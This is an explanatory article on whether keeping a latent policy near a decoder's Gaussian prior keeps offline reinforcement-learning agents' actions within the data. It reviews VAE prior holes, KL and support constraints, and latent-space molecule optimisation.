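# Does staying close to a latent prior keep an agent's actions in distribution?

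## The claim and what it assumes

In machine learning, an agent is a program that observes its situation, called the state, and responds with an action. The rule that maps states to actions is its policy. Many policies output actions directly, such as a voltage for each of a robot's motors. Others output a latent, a vector of numbers with no fixed meaning of its own, which a second network, the decoder, turns into an action. Engineers train the decoder on recorded behaviour, then train the policy to choose latents that bring high reward.

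The decoder comes with a latent prior, the distribution that latents are meant to come from, which is usually a standard Gaussian (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every coordinate). The reasoning is that if the latent stays where the prior has most of its mass, the decoder will produce only actions like those in the data. This apparent safeguard is part of the appeal, and it matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent cannot try out its actions before deployment.

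### Learning from a fixed record

A reinforcement learning agent ordinarily learns by acting, receiving a reward and adjusting. In the offline version, it learns without taking new actions. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define the task as learning the best possible policy from a static dataset, and one of their examples is a home robot that learns to cook from everything it has recorded before. Suppose such a robot has logs of people and programs stirring soup. Each entry holds a state *s* (camera images and joint positions), an action *a* (a motor command), a reward *r* (high if the soup is mixed and still in the pot) and the next state *s′*. The behaviour policy, written β, is the mixture of people and programs that produced the logs.

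The usual method trains two networks. One is the critic, Q(s, a), which estimates how much reward will follow if the robot takes action *a* in state *s* and then continues with its policy π. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. For each log entry, training moves Q(s, a) toward the target

r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)),

which is the recorded reward plus the critic's own estimate for what comes next. The other network is the policy, and training moves it toward whatever actions the critic scores highest.

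The problem is in the second term. The state *s′* comes from the logs, but the action π(s′) comes from the new policy, and the logs may contain nothing like it. Suppose nobody ever stirred fast. The critic still returns a value for fast stirring, because a neural network produces an output for any input, but there is no data to check that value against. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this extrapolation error, meaning unrealistic value estimates for state-action pairs missing from the data. Missing data is the most obvious cause, and they give two others. The logs may contain too few outcomes of an action to show how the world responds on average, and the training loss weights each pair by how often it occurs in the logs rather than by how often the new policy would choose it, which is what matters.

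Random errors in both directions might do little harm by themselves, but policy training maximises the critic's score, so it favours actions with positive errors, as Levine and colleagues explain. If the critic overrates fast stirring, the policy will learn to stir fast. An online robot would then splash the soup and get a poor reward, which would correct the critic, but an offline robot gets no such feedback.

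The error also spreads, since an overestimated value at *s′* enters the target for the state before it. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019) show that the critic's total error after a round of training is at most the new error from that round plus γ times the worst error carried over from the next state. If every round adds at most δ, the bound on the total error converges to δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ when γ = 0.99.

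One remedy is to keep the policy away from actions that don't appear in the logs. A latent prior is a way to do this without writing an explicit rule about actions, and people expect it to work because of how the decoder learns.

### How a decoder learns

The standard example is the variational autoencoder, or VAE. De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2024), in *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models*, describe the story it assumes about the data: nature draws a latent *z* from the prior p(z), then draws an item *x*, say an image, from a distribution p(x | z) that depends on *z*. The decoder is the network that computes p(x | z). Training also needs to know which latents go with which existing items, so a second network, the encoder, takes *x* and returns a distribution q(z | x), usually a Gaussian with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The two networks train together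 to maximise

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)), with *z* drawn from q(z | x).

KL here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. For distributions q and p,

KL(q ‖ p) = E[log q(z) − log p(z)], with *z* drawn from q.

The divergence is the average, over draws from q, of the draw's log probability under q minus its log probability under p. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions match. It is infinite if q gives probability to something p rules out. Swapping q and p generally changes the result, because the average is over draws from q alone.

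The first term of the objective measures reconstruction. It is the average log-probability that the decoder gives to the original item, using latents drawn from the encoder's distribution for that item. For a Gaussian decoder of fixed width, maximising this term is equivalent to minimising squared error. The second term penalises the encoder's distribution for differing from the prior. With a standard Gaussian prior, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) per coordinate, so a coordinate with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 adds about 0.82 nats. The two terms conflict because narrow, well-separated codes improve reconstruction, but the penalty is zero only when every item has the same code distribution, which would leave the decoder with no information about *x*. The first term minus the second is a lower bound on log p(x), the log-probability that the whole model gives to the item. The gap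 between log p(x) and this bound is the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the exact posterior, so it cannot be negative.

In this objective, the latents in the reconstruction term come from the encoder. The prior appears only in the second term, which pulls the encoder's distribution toward it. The decoder therefore trains on latents from the aggregated posterior, the distribution that the encoder produces over the whole dataset, and never on draws from the prior. A latent hole is a region where the aggregated posterior has low density but the prior does not.

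For a robot, the decoder must also take account of the state. Fujimoto and colleagues use a conditional VAE: the encoder receives *s* and *a*, the decoder receives *s* and *z* and returns an action *ã*, and the loss to minimise is

(a − ã)² + KL(N(μ, σ) ‖ N(0, 1)).

After training, the encoder is no longer needed. With the same pot in view, the decoder might turn one latent into a slow clockwise stroke and another into a scrape along the bottom. Fujimoto and colleagues draw several latents at random, decode them, adjust the resulting actions slightly and take the one the critic scores highest. In *PLAS*, Zhou, Bajracharya and Held (2020) replace the random draw with a latent policy, a network that reinforcement learning trains to output the best-scoring latent for each state. This seems to save a little computation, but it also replaces a choice among a few random samples with a directed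 search for high-scoring actions.

Later agents use two other kinds of decoder, both covered in the survey *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (Chen, Ganguly and colleagues, 2024). One, the normalizing flow, is built from invertible steps, so each action corresponds to exactly one latent. This allows the probability density of any action to be computed exactly, and training raises that density for the recorded actions.

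A diffusion policy starts from Gaussian noise and removes it in many small steps, using a network trained to recover recorded actions from noisy copies. A flow-matching policy learns a velocity field and follows it from noise to action. In both, the starting noise can serve as the latent.

### The argument for the safeguard

Zhou and colleagues state the case for latent constraints in its original form. If the conditional VAE fits the data well, the behaviour policy's probability for an action equals the decoder's probability averaged over the prior:

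p(a | s) = ∫ p(a | s, z) p(z | s) dz.

The claim is that a latent with high prior probability will decode to an action with high probability under the behaviour policy "in expectation". Since the prior is a plain Gaussian, it is easy to keep latents near it, for instance by bounding each coordinate. *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same argument when applying the method to conversation.

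The argument is weakest at the phrase "in expectation". The integral is over latents drawn at random from the prior, but a latent policy does not choose at random. Suppose that in some state 1% of the prior's mass decodes to strokes nobody recorded. Random draws would produce such a stroke 1% of the time, but a latent policy trained against a critic that overrates those strokes could produce one every time, using latents that are typical under the prior.

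A limit on the KL divergence between the latent policy and the prior gives a firmer guarantee. Passing two distributions through the same decoder can never increase the divergence between them (the data-processing inequality). So if a latent policy stays within half a nat of the prior, its decoded actions stay within half a nat of what the decoder would produce from random draws from the prior. But this guarantee is relative to the decoder's imitation of the data, which may be poor. It also doesn't cover a policy that outputs one exact latent per state, because the divergence of a single point from a Gaussian is infinite.

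### Density, support and safety

"Staying close to the data" can mean several things. A density constraint requires the new policy to give actions roughly the same probabilities as the behaviour policy β did. A support constraint requires only that the new policy avoid actions β never takes. In practice, estimated probabilities are seldom exactly zero, so researchers set a threshold. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) defines the support in state *s* as the actions with β(a | s) > ε. According to *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the policy should ideally be unrestricted within the support.

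Levine and colleagues illustrate the difference with a behaviour policy that acts uniformly at random. If the soup robot's logs contain a hundred stirring speeds in equal proportion, a policy that always picks the best speed stays within the support, but its KL divergence from the behaviour policy is ln 100, about 4.6 nats. A tight KL limit would force the robot to keep choosing speeds nearly at random. Mao and colleagues prove more generally that, under a density constraint, a policy's expected reward can exceed the behaviour policy's by at most a margin that shrinks as the constraint tightens. If the behaviour policy performs poorly, a tightly constrained policy will too, even if the logs contain some excellent actions.

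A density constraint can also be too loose. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, warn that divergence penalties may fail to keep out-of-distribution actions away. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses an action once in ten thousand times, and a new policy chooses it once in a hundred but otherwise keeps the old proportions. The new policy's KL divergence from the behaviour policy is only 0.036 nats. KL is an average over actions, so a rare action contributes little to it, even after becoming a hundred times more frequent.

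Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, place these constraints on a single scale. Their optimal policy is proportional to

exp(Q(s, a)/α) · β(a | s)^(λ/α),

where α sets how much randomness the policy keeps and λ sets the pull of the data. At λ = α this is the familiar KL-constrained policy. Large λ gives something close to imitation. At λ = 0 the behaviour policy's probabilities drop out, and only its support still matters, because training uses recorded actions alone. Han and colleagues enforce their limit on average over the states in the dataset, since a separate limit for each state would be impractical. The policy can therefore stray in a few states and make up for it elsewhere.

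An action is in distribution if the training data contain that kind of action in that state. It can still be unsafe, because the data may contain bad behaviour. For one of their test datasets, Fujimoto and colleagues took an expert policy, replaced its action with a random one 30% of the time and added heavy noise to the rest. Every clumsy action in such a dataset is in distribution. But if nobody in the logs ever switched off the stove, switching it off is out of distribution, even when the pot is boiling over and that is the sensible thing to do.

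### The five links

The claim that a latent prior keeps an agent on familiar ground, and thereby makes offline learning work, is a chain of separate assumptions.

1. The latent stays where the prior has mass. Engineers can enforce this directly, although a region of high density need not hold much mass: in many dimensions, nearly all draws from a Gaussian fall in a thin shell some way out from the centre.

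2. Training covered the decoder at that latent. The prior cannot vouch for this, because the training latents came from the encoder. The two distributions have to overlap in fact.

3. The decoder's output there resembles the data. Training at a latent does not ensure a good output. If half the recorded motions pass to the left of the pot and half to the right, a model too simple to represent both may average them and send the arm into the pot. Levine and colleagues raise this averaging problem for fitted behaviour models in general, and Mao and colleagues consider accurate modelling of such data the main difficulty for support constraints.

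4. The current state is one the data cover. The decoder takes the state as an input too, and a latent limit does nothing about that input. During offline training every state comes from the logs, so the problem appears only when the robot starts to act. A small mistake then leads to a slightly unfamiliar state, where further mistakes are more likely. For plain imitation, Levine and colleagues cite a worst-case bound on the expected number of mistakes that grows with H²ε, where H is the number of steps and ε the error rate on familiar states. With a hundred steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is ten mistakes. If the agent could instead gather corrections in the states it actually reaches, the bound would grow with Hε, here a tenth of a mistake.

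5. The critic is right about the actions that remain. Removing unfamiliar actions removes the worst extrapolation, but a critic can still overfit a small dataset or misjudge an action that occurs in it only a few times.

If the first four links hold, the action is in distribution. The fifth determines whether it is also a good choice among the available actions. Each of the eight cases that follow tests one or more of these links. An image autoencoder, for example, has no state and no critic, so it can test only the latent and the decoder. For agents, checking whether the decoder kept to the data requires comparing the decoded actions with the recorded ones. Scores are not enough, because a robot may score high with an unrecorded stroke that happens to work, or low with a common stroke that the critic overrated.

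## Image and text autoencoders: parts of the prior the decoder never saw

Image and text autoencoders give a clean test of the second step in the argument, the assumption that the decoder was trained on latents from everywhere the prior has mass. Researchers have repeatedly found that this assumption fails. In trained VAEs, the prior differs from the aggregated posterior unless the latents carry almost no information.

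### Why training leaves gaps

The KL term in the VAE objective compares the prior with the code distribution of one item at a time. Its average over the dataset splits into two parts:

average KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) = KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) + I(x; z).

Here q(z) is the aggregated posterior, and I(x; z) is the mutual information between item and latent, which measures how much information a latent carries about which item it came from. Only the first part of the penalty measures the mismatch with the prior. Training to reduce the penalty pushes both parts down, but training for better reconstruction pushes the mutual information up.

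*Distribution Matching Variational AutoEncoder* (2025) describes how, with a powerful decoder, the encoder can give each item a narrow code and leave gaps between the codes. Suppose a dataset has two items and one latent coordinate, and the encoder gives the items means of −1 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each item's penalty is about 2.3 nats. A latent can always be traced to its item, which accounts for ln 2, or 0.7 nats, and the other 1.6 nats come from the mismatch between the overall distribution of training latents and the prior. The interval from −0.7 to 0.7 holds 52% of the prior's mass but only about 0.14% of training latents.

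*Distribution Matching in Variational Inference* (Rosca, Lakshminarayanan and Mohamed, 2018) measured the mismatch between the latents and the prior in VAEs trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The mismatch was 44.7 nats with a simple decoder distribution and 256.7 nats with one that could model pixel values more precisely. The second model reconstructed images better, but to do so its encoder had to put more information into the latents, which moved them further from the prior. Giving the encoder more flexible distributions over the latents, built from normalizing flows, didn't improve the match.

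### How large a hole fits under a small divergence

Sinha, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *D2C*, give a formal definition of a hole. The aggregated posterior q has an (ε, δ)-prior hole if some set S of latents satisfies

p(S) ≥ δ and q(S) ≤ ε, with δ > ε.

A random draw from the prior lands in S with probability at least δ, but a training latent lands there with probability at most ε. The two-item encoder has a hole with δ = 0.51 and ε = 0.0014. A hole is worrying when δ is large and ε is around one over the number of training items, because generation then often uses a region that training latents hardly ever landed in.

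Sinha and colleagues prove that the divergence between the encoder's distribution q and the prior p can be far below what real VAEs reach and still leave large holes, meaning regions that the prior covers but the encoder never uses. For example, if a standard Gaussian prior is cut into concentric rings of equal mass, and the encoder uses every other ring at twice the prior's density, the skipped rings hold half the prior's mass. In the rings the encoder uses, q is exactly twice p, so log q − log p equals ln 2. The KL divergence is the average of that difference over draws from q, so it is also ln 2, about 0.69 nats.

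An encoder that avoids a share *h* of the prior's mass has a divergence of at least −ln(1 − h) nats. That minimum is 0.01 nats for 1% of the mass, 0.11 for a tenth, 0.69 for half and 2.3 for nine tenths. Sinha and colleagues contrast their 0.69 nats with the roughly 2,810 reported for NVAE, a large image model. The NVAE figure probably includes mutual information as well as mismatch, which would exaggerate the contrast. The 44.7 nats from Rosca and colleagues is mismatch alone, and an encoder could have that divergence while using only 4 × 10⁻²⁰ of the prior's mass.

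The Wasserstein distance, another common measure, also fails on the rings. It depends on how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other, and here the mass of each skipped ring only has to move to a neighbouring ring. As the rings get thinner, the distance shrinks toward zero, while the KL divergence and the total size of the hole stay the same.

This proves that holes can exist even when the divergence is low, but not that trained encoders produce them. Very thin holes may also be harmless, because every latent in a thin ring is right beside trained latents, and a smooth decoder would produce similar outputs for both. Testing whether holes matter in practice requires decoding latents from them.

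### Decoding the holes in image models

Rosca and colleagues did this for VAEs trained on CIFAR-10, on CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces) and on ColorMNIST (coloured handwritten digits). They drew latents from the prior and estimated each one's density under the aggregated posterior by averaging over the dataset,

q(z) ≈ (1/N) Σ q(z | xₙ).

They then sorted the latents by this density, kept the lowest and decoded them.

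The generated digits had thickened lines, and the faces and photographs had strong white backgrounds. When Rosca and colleagues looked for the closest training images by pixel distance, they found similar ones, but these were unusual for the dataset. They hypothesize that the encoder places little mass in the latent regions that represent rare kinds of image. Pixel distance is a crude way to decide whether two images are of the same kind, but this evidence suggests that the decoder produced rare kinds of image rather than images entirely unlike the training data. Such images would violate a density constraint but might satisfy a loose support constraint.

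Rosca and colleagues plotted the latents behind these images with t-SNE, which flattens many dimensions into two. The latents were scattered across the prior, and the plot showed large pockets that the aggregated posterior did not cover. t-SNE distorts distances, so the plot can't establish the shape of these pockets. But all of these latents were ordinary random draws from the prior, so a limit on the latent that is loose enough to admit most prior draws will admit most of these too.

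A VAE's lower bound on log p(x), which estimates how likely an image is, does not reliably identify images that are atypical of the data. On ColorMNIST the bad digits scored below the real data, but on CelebA and CIFAR-10 the images from the holes scored above real images. The KL penalty for these images was generally higher than usual, so they must have gained more on reconstruction than they lost on the penalty. Plain white backgrounds are presumably easy to reproduce pixel by pixel, and the images had come from the same decoder.

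### Jumps in text decoders

*On the Latent Holes of VAEs for Text Generation* (Li, Peng and Lin, 2021) compares two indicators of a hole. The first, from Falorsi and colleagues, takes two neighbouring latents and divides the distance between their decoder outputs by the distance between the latents. An unusually large ratio means that the output changes abruptly. The second, from Xu and colleagues, averages a latent's negative log-likelihood under the code distributions of the training items, so a high value marks a place far from the training codes.

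Li and colleagues use the ratio because, they argue, it catches everything the likelihood indicator catches, and more. They compare outputs using a Wasserstein distance because sentences can't be subtracted from one another. This method finds discontinuities, which are not quite latent holes in the sense of missing training mass, because the decoder's output can change abruptly between two latents that are both well covered.

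Their VAEs have 32 latent dimensions, far too many to search on a grid. The search therefore goes as follows:

1. Reduce the latents to a few principal components, eight in the main experiments.
2. Draw a box around eight encoded training sentences.
3. Start at a random point in the box and move along lines parallel to its axes, in steps one hundredth as long as the smallest standard deviation among the training codes.
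4. At each step, convert the point back to 32 dimensions, decode it and compute the ratio.
5. Flag a ratio that exceeds the upper quartile by more than 1.5 times the interquartile range, and start new lines from there, since discontinuities tend to cluster.

In most cases, this method found more than 200 discontinuities in under five minutes on one graphics card. The earlier methods often needed at least half an hour to find a single discontinuity.

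Li and colleagues ran the search 50 times for each combination of five text VAEs and four datasets, which gave 10,000 flagged latents per combination. They scored the decoded sentences by their perplexity under GPT, an early language model; lower perplexity means more predictable text. For the basic VAE trained on Yelp reviews, the average perplexity was 428 at flagged latents, 386 at unflagged latents next to them and 18,241 for an untrained decoder. On Wikipedia sentences, the averages were 2,443, 2,357 and 5,377. The difference between flagged and unflagged latents was statistically significant in 18 of the 20 combinations, but small compared with the difference between either group and an untrained decoder. One flagged latent decoded to "the bridge was an old gentleman", which is grammatical but makes no sense.

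The number of discontinuities is harder to interpret than the perplexity. In one run, a search along 85 lines through a box about 0.1 wide, in a latent space more than 5 wide, found over 200 discontinuities. But the rule flags any ratio that stands out from the others, so it would flag something in almost any decoder. Within each dataset, models with denser discontinuities produced worse text (absolute rank correlation of at least 0.70), which is better evidence that the discontinuities matter.

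The search boxes surrounded encoded training sentences, so at least some of these jumps are probably close to latent codes the decoder was trained on. If so, they would remain even if the prior matched the aggregated posterior perfectly. They would be a problem with the third link, whether the decoder's output resembles the data even in regions that training covered.

### The weight on the KL penalty

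Engineers often multiply the KL penalty by a weight. The penalty is the sum of mismatch and information, so a larger weight reduces both. *Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) reports the trade-off for VAEs with 32 latent coordinates, trained on text from Yahoo. In the paper, a coordinate is active if its mean code varies enough between sentences, and consistent if its distribution over the dataset matches the prior. The mismatch column below follows from the paper's figures by subtraction.

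| KL weight | Average penalty (nats) | Information (nats) | Mismatch (nats) | Active coordinates | Consistent coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 32 |
| 0.4 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.3 | 3 | 31 |
| 0.2 | 30.1 | 9.2 | 20.9 | 22 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 83.7 | 9.2 | 74.5 | 32 | 0 |

At full weight, the encoder returns the prior for every sentence and the decoder does not use the latent, which is called posterior collapse. At a weight of 0.1, the latent identifies the sentence as well as possible (9.2 nats, or ln 10,000, for 10,000 test sentences), but no coordinate matches the prior. At a weight of 0.4, only three coordinates are active, and even the small mismatch of 0.3 nats would allow a hole with about a quarter of the prior's mass.

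Collapse can also be partial. *Matching Aggregate Posteriors in the Variational Autoencoder* (Saha, Joshi and Whitaker, 2023) explains that a heavier weight may collapse some of the coordinates, which the decoder then tends to ignore, and reconstruction suffers. *λ-VAE* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the mutual information between data and latent is about zero.

*Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a threshold for collapse. Collapse sets in when the decoder's variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix. The decoder's variance is the amount of noise the model assumes in each output, and the eigenvalue is the variance of the data along the direction in which they vary most. When the assumed noise is larger than this, the model can attribute all differences between items to noise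 without using the latent. With a Gaussian decoder, assuming more noise shrinks the reconstruction term relative to the KL penalty, so it has the same effect as a heavier KL weight.

Under complete collapse, all of the soup robot's latents would decode to the same stroke, or to a random choice from the same mixture of strokes. The latent constraint would be safe but useless, because the latent policy could not affect which stroke the robot made.

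### Repairs to the encoder

One way to avoid the trade-off is to penalise the mismatch without penalising the information. Zhang and colleagues replace the usual penalty with one on the aggregated posterior of each training batch, computed separately for each coordinate. On the Yahoo data, all 32 coordinates were active and consistent, and the information was 9.1 nats. But when the latents came from the prior, held-out text had an average log-likelihood of −358.0, lower than the collapsed VAE's −330.7.

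The count of consistent coordinates also overstates how complete the repair is. The average KL penalty in that model was 70.8 nats. Subtracting 9.1 nats of information leaves about 62 nats of mismatch between the joint distribution of all the coordinates and the prior. A latent distribution can match the prior in each coordinate and still miss most of the space, just as points spread evenly over the black squares of a chessboard fill every row and column equally but miss half the board.

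Saha and colleagues work on the joint distribution directly. They encode a random subset of the training data, place a Gaussian at each code and use the sum of the Gaussians to estimate the aggregated posterior. Training then moves this estimate toward the prior. Such estimates usually fail in high dimensions because they depend heavily on the width of the Gaussians, but Saha and colleagues give a way to set the width that they say works in more than 100 dimensions.

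### Repairs to the prior

The other approach is to accept whatever distribution the encoder produces and learn a prior that fits it. The aggregated posterior itself fits best, but Bauer and Mnih (2019) point out in *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* that using it as the prior essentially memorises the training set. The VampPrior, a known compromise, averages the encoder's distributions for K artificial inputs learned during training (*VAMP-Diff*, 2026). Its best results took 500 or 1,000 such inputs and hundreds of thousands of parameters.

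Bauer and Mnih's own method filters draws from the Gaussian. A small network gives each latent z an acceptance probability a(z), and the sampler redraws until it accepts one. On the MNIST handwritten digits, this improved the average negative log-likelihood of test images from 84.97 to 82.67 nats, but the sampler accepted only about two draws in a million. To save time, Bauer and Mnih normally accept the hundredth draw regardless. The acceptance rate before that point rises to about 1.5%, and the score is still 83.05 nats. By their formula, though, around 22% of the samples then come straight from the unfiltered Gaussian and can fall in its holes.

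The acceptance network may be more useful than the sampler. Bauer and Mnih ranked 10,000 draws from the Gaussian by the network's output, a(z), and decoded the highest and lowest. Draws with values near 1 gave clean digits, and those below 10⁻¹⁰ gave poor ones. The ranking worked about as well when they fitted the network to an already trained VAE. So a learned filter can detect bad latents that can't be identified by their Gaussian density.

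*Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs* (Dutta, Amballa and colleagues, 2025) also reweights the Gaussian. Its prior is proportional to exp(−f(z)) times the Gaussian density. The energy f is a network trained to output high values where encoder latents are scarce. Sampling from such a prior usually takes a long random walk for each latent, so the paper trains a normalizing flow to produce samples in a single pass. Drawing 500 candidates from the flow and choosing one according to the energy gives better samples but takes more computation.

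They measure the severity of holes by maximum mean discrepancy, which compares samples from two distributions and is lower when the distributions are more alike. It was 0.3532 for the plain VAE, 0.2978 for NCP (an earlier energy-based prior), 0.2787 for their flow and 0.2448 with the candidate step. The lowest value is 31% below the plain VAE's, but that doesn't mean 31% of the holes were removed, because the discrepancy doesn't measure how much prior mass lies in regions the encoder avoids.

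Image quality also improved, as measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). On CelebA, FID fell from 48.73 to 38.96 with the flow and to 35.90 with the candidate step. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 108.6 to 77.17 and 76.43, respectively. Dutta and colleagues suspect that the decoder, which they had left unchanged, limited the CIFAR-10 results. The flow took 0.79 milliseconds per image, and choosing among 500 candidates took 3.37 milliseconds.

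They also trained VAEs with different KL weights and fitted the learned priors to each. With a very heavy weight, all the priors gave about the same poor image quality, because there were hardly any holes to repair but the VAEs reconstructed badly. With light weights, their prior did much better than both the plain Gaussian and NCP. This supports using a light weight to keep the information, then repairing the prior.

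Sinha and colleagues train a diffusion model on the encoder's latents. To generate an image, the diffusion model turns Gaussian noise into a latent, and the decoder turns that latent into an image. They argue that this removes holes by construction, because adding enough noise to any set of latents produces a standard Gaussian, so training and generation start from the same distribution. On CIFAR-10 their model reached an FID of 10.15, against 51.71 for NVAE, although they caution that such comparisons do not control for architecture or computing power. *Empirical Variational Autoencoder* (2026) similarly reports that an autoregressive prior, which predicts each part of the latent from the parts before it, made generated images much better and left reconstruction about as good as before.

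The argument from construction covers only the noise at the start. Recent measurements show that the learned denoising steps still make errors. *A Latent Distribution Perspective on Evaluating and Improving Latent Generative Models* (2026) compared encoder latents with latents from a modern image generator. A linear classifier applied after the decoder's first block could tell the two apart almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999, where 0.5 is chance. The difference was more moderate in the latents themselves, so the decoder had amplified it.

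### Repairs to the decoder

If some mismatch is unavoidable, engineers can train the decoder to tolerate more of it. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) adds Gaussian noise to the latents during decoder training, so that the decoder learns to handle a neighbourhood around each code, but the reconstructions lose fine detail. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) fine-tunes a decoder in a similar way and also adds noise when generating, with an adjustable strength because different generators make errors of different sizes. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) uses the same technique for text. This noise can fill narrow gaps between codes, but it leaves the decoder untrained on wide regions that contain no codes.

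A more targeted repair is to retrain the decoder on the latents it will receive. *Sample-Aligned Decoders for Latent Generative Models* (2026) does this for image generators and finds that the benefit depends on where the latents come from. A decoder retrained for one sampling procedure made images slightly worse under another, raising FID from 2.76 to 2.82. Retraining for that second procedure instead lowered FID from 2.76 to 2.28. On latents from a different generator, a retrained decoder did much worse, raising a related distance score from 47.2 to 59.4.

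The same work tried to detect unfamiliar latents by re-encoding them and measuring how much they changed. Generated latents changed by 1.6% and encoder latents by 1.7%, and a detector based on the size of the change did no better than chance. Yet the generated latents had standard deviations 5 to 20% larger, and a neural network could usually tell the two sets apart from the pattern of the change. Latents can therefore pass a simple check individually and still differ as a group from those the decoder trained on. A latent policy also produces latents with their own distribution, and unlike an image generator, it is optimized to produce the ones that score highest.

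## Molecule design: what an optimiser finds in latent space

In molecule design, an optimiser chooses the latents, whereas the image and text studies mostly decoded random ones. The optimiser looks for latents whose decoded molecules score highest on some property, much as a latent policy looks for latents whose decoded actions score highest under the critic. Both setups have a decoder, a prior and a search for high scores, although molecule design has no agent or state. Software can also determine in a fraction of a second whether a decoded string describes a possible molecule, while robot engineers have no such test for an action like a stirring stroke.

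*Automatic Chemical Design Using a Data-Driven Continuous Representation of Molecules* (Gómez-Bombarelli, Wei and colleagues, 2016) introduced the approach. It represents molecules as SMILES strings, lines of text in which letters stand for atoms and other symbols mark bonds, branches and rings. The string C1CCCCC1 describes a ring of six carbon atoms, but C1CCCCC2 is invalid because it opens two rings and closes neither. The share of newly generated strings that were valid ranged from 70% to less than 1%, depending on factors such as the number of atoms and the density of the training data.

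They warned that a plain autoencoder may have large "dead areas" that decode to invalid strings, so they used a VAE. The noise a VAE adds to each code should force the decoder to handle a wider range of latents, and the KL penalty should spread the codes across the space. In the trained model, each latent coordinate was roughly normally distributed over 5,000 held-out molecules, but checking one coordinate at a time cannot rule out holes in the space.

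### The search, step by step

Bayesian optimisation is a way to maximise a score that is expensive to measure, such as the result of a laboratory test. The latent-space version goes as follows:

1. Train a VAE on a large collection of molecules, typically about 250,000 from a public database called ZINC.
2. Encode a few hundred molecules whose scores are known, and fit a surrogate, a model that predicts the score from the latent. This is usually a Gaussian process, which gives each latent a predicted score and a standard deviation that grows with distance from the latents already measured.
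3. Find the latent that maximises an acquisition function, which combines the prediction with its uncertainty. A common choice is the expected improvement, E[max(f(z) − best, 0)], where f(z) is the uncertain score and "best" is the highest score so far.
4. Decode that latent into a molecule.
5. Measure the molecule's score, add it to the data, refit the surrogate and return to step 3.

The surrogate has the critic's job, but step 5 corrects its mistakes, as nothing does for an offline critic.

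The acquisition function rewards uncertainty, which can draw the search into dead areas. Suppose the surrogate predicts that a latent near known molecules will equal the best score so far, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its expected improvement is 0.04. A remote latent with a predicted score one unit below the best and a standard deviation of 2 has an expected improvement of 0.40, so the optimiser picks it. That choice would be reasonable if the decoder worked equally well everywhere, but expected improvement leaves out the chance that the decoder will return nonsense. Ronen, Humayun and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating over-exploration in latent space optimization using LES*, call this problem over-exploration.

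### What the optimiser's latents decode to

In *Constrained Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Chemical Design*, Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato (2017) tested whether the optimiser chooses latents in regions where the decoder fails. Their decoder picks characters at random from its predicted probabilities, so one latent can produce many strings. They therefore took sets of 50 latents and decoded each latent 500 times. Three sets were training latents with about 1%, 10% or 50% noise added, and another came from Bayesian optimisation. The share of valid strings fell as the noise grew, and it was lowest for the optimiser's latents.

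Far from the data, the decoder also often produced methane. Methane's SMILES string is the single letter C, by far the most common character in the training strings, so a C followed by a stop is a likely output when the latent carries little information. Methane is a valid molecule but useless as a drug, so Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato counted an output as "drug-like" only if it was valid and its string had roughly five characters or more, which is still a very weak requirement.

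They added a classifier that predicts whether a latent will decode to such molecules. They trained it on 117,440 latents that did and as many drawn evenly from the search space, then multiplied each latent's expected improvement by its predicted probability of success. Over 20 rounds of 50 latents, more than 80% of the chosen latents decoded to drug-like molecules, compared with less than 5% without the classifier. The number of distinct new molecules rose much less, perhaps partly because the constrained search found the same molecules repeatedly.

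The score in that comparison was penalised logP, which much of this research uses. LogP is the base-10 logarithm of a molecule's concentration in octanol, an oily solvent, relative to its concentration in water. The penalised version subtracts points for molecules that are hard to make or contain large rings. As Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato point out, chemists want logP within a certain range, not as high as possible. Penalised logP is therefore a poor goal for drug design, though it is useful for testing how an optimiser behaves when its score is flawed.

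The share of valid outputs depends heavily on the size of the search region. *Improving black-box optimization in VAE latent space using decoder uncertainty* (Notin, Hernández-Lobato and Gal, 2021) reports Bayesian optimisation in a 56-dimensional latent space, with the search confined to boxes of three sizes. With a box limit of 5, 22% of the outputs were valid, compared with about 1% for limits of 10 and 15. All three boxes extend far beyond the region where prior samples usually fall. A point drawn uniformly from the smallest box is typically 2.9 times as far from the centre as a draw from the prior. These results therefore mostly show what happens when the latent leaves the prior, which violates the first link of the argument, and are only weak evidence about holes inside the prior.

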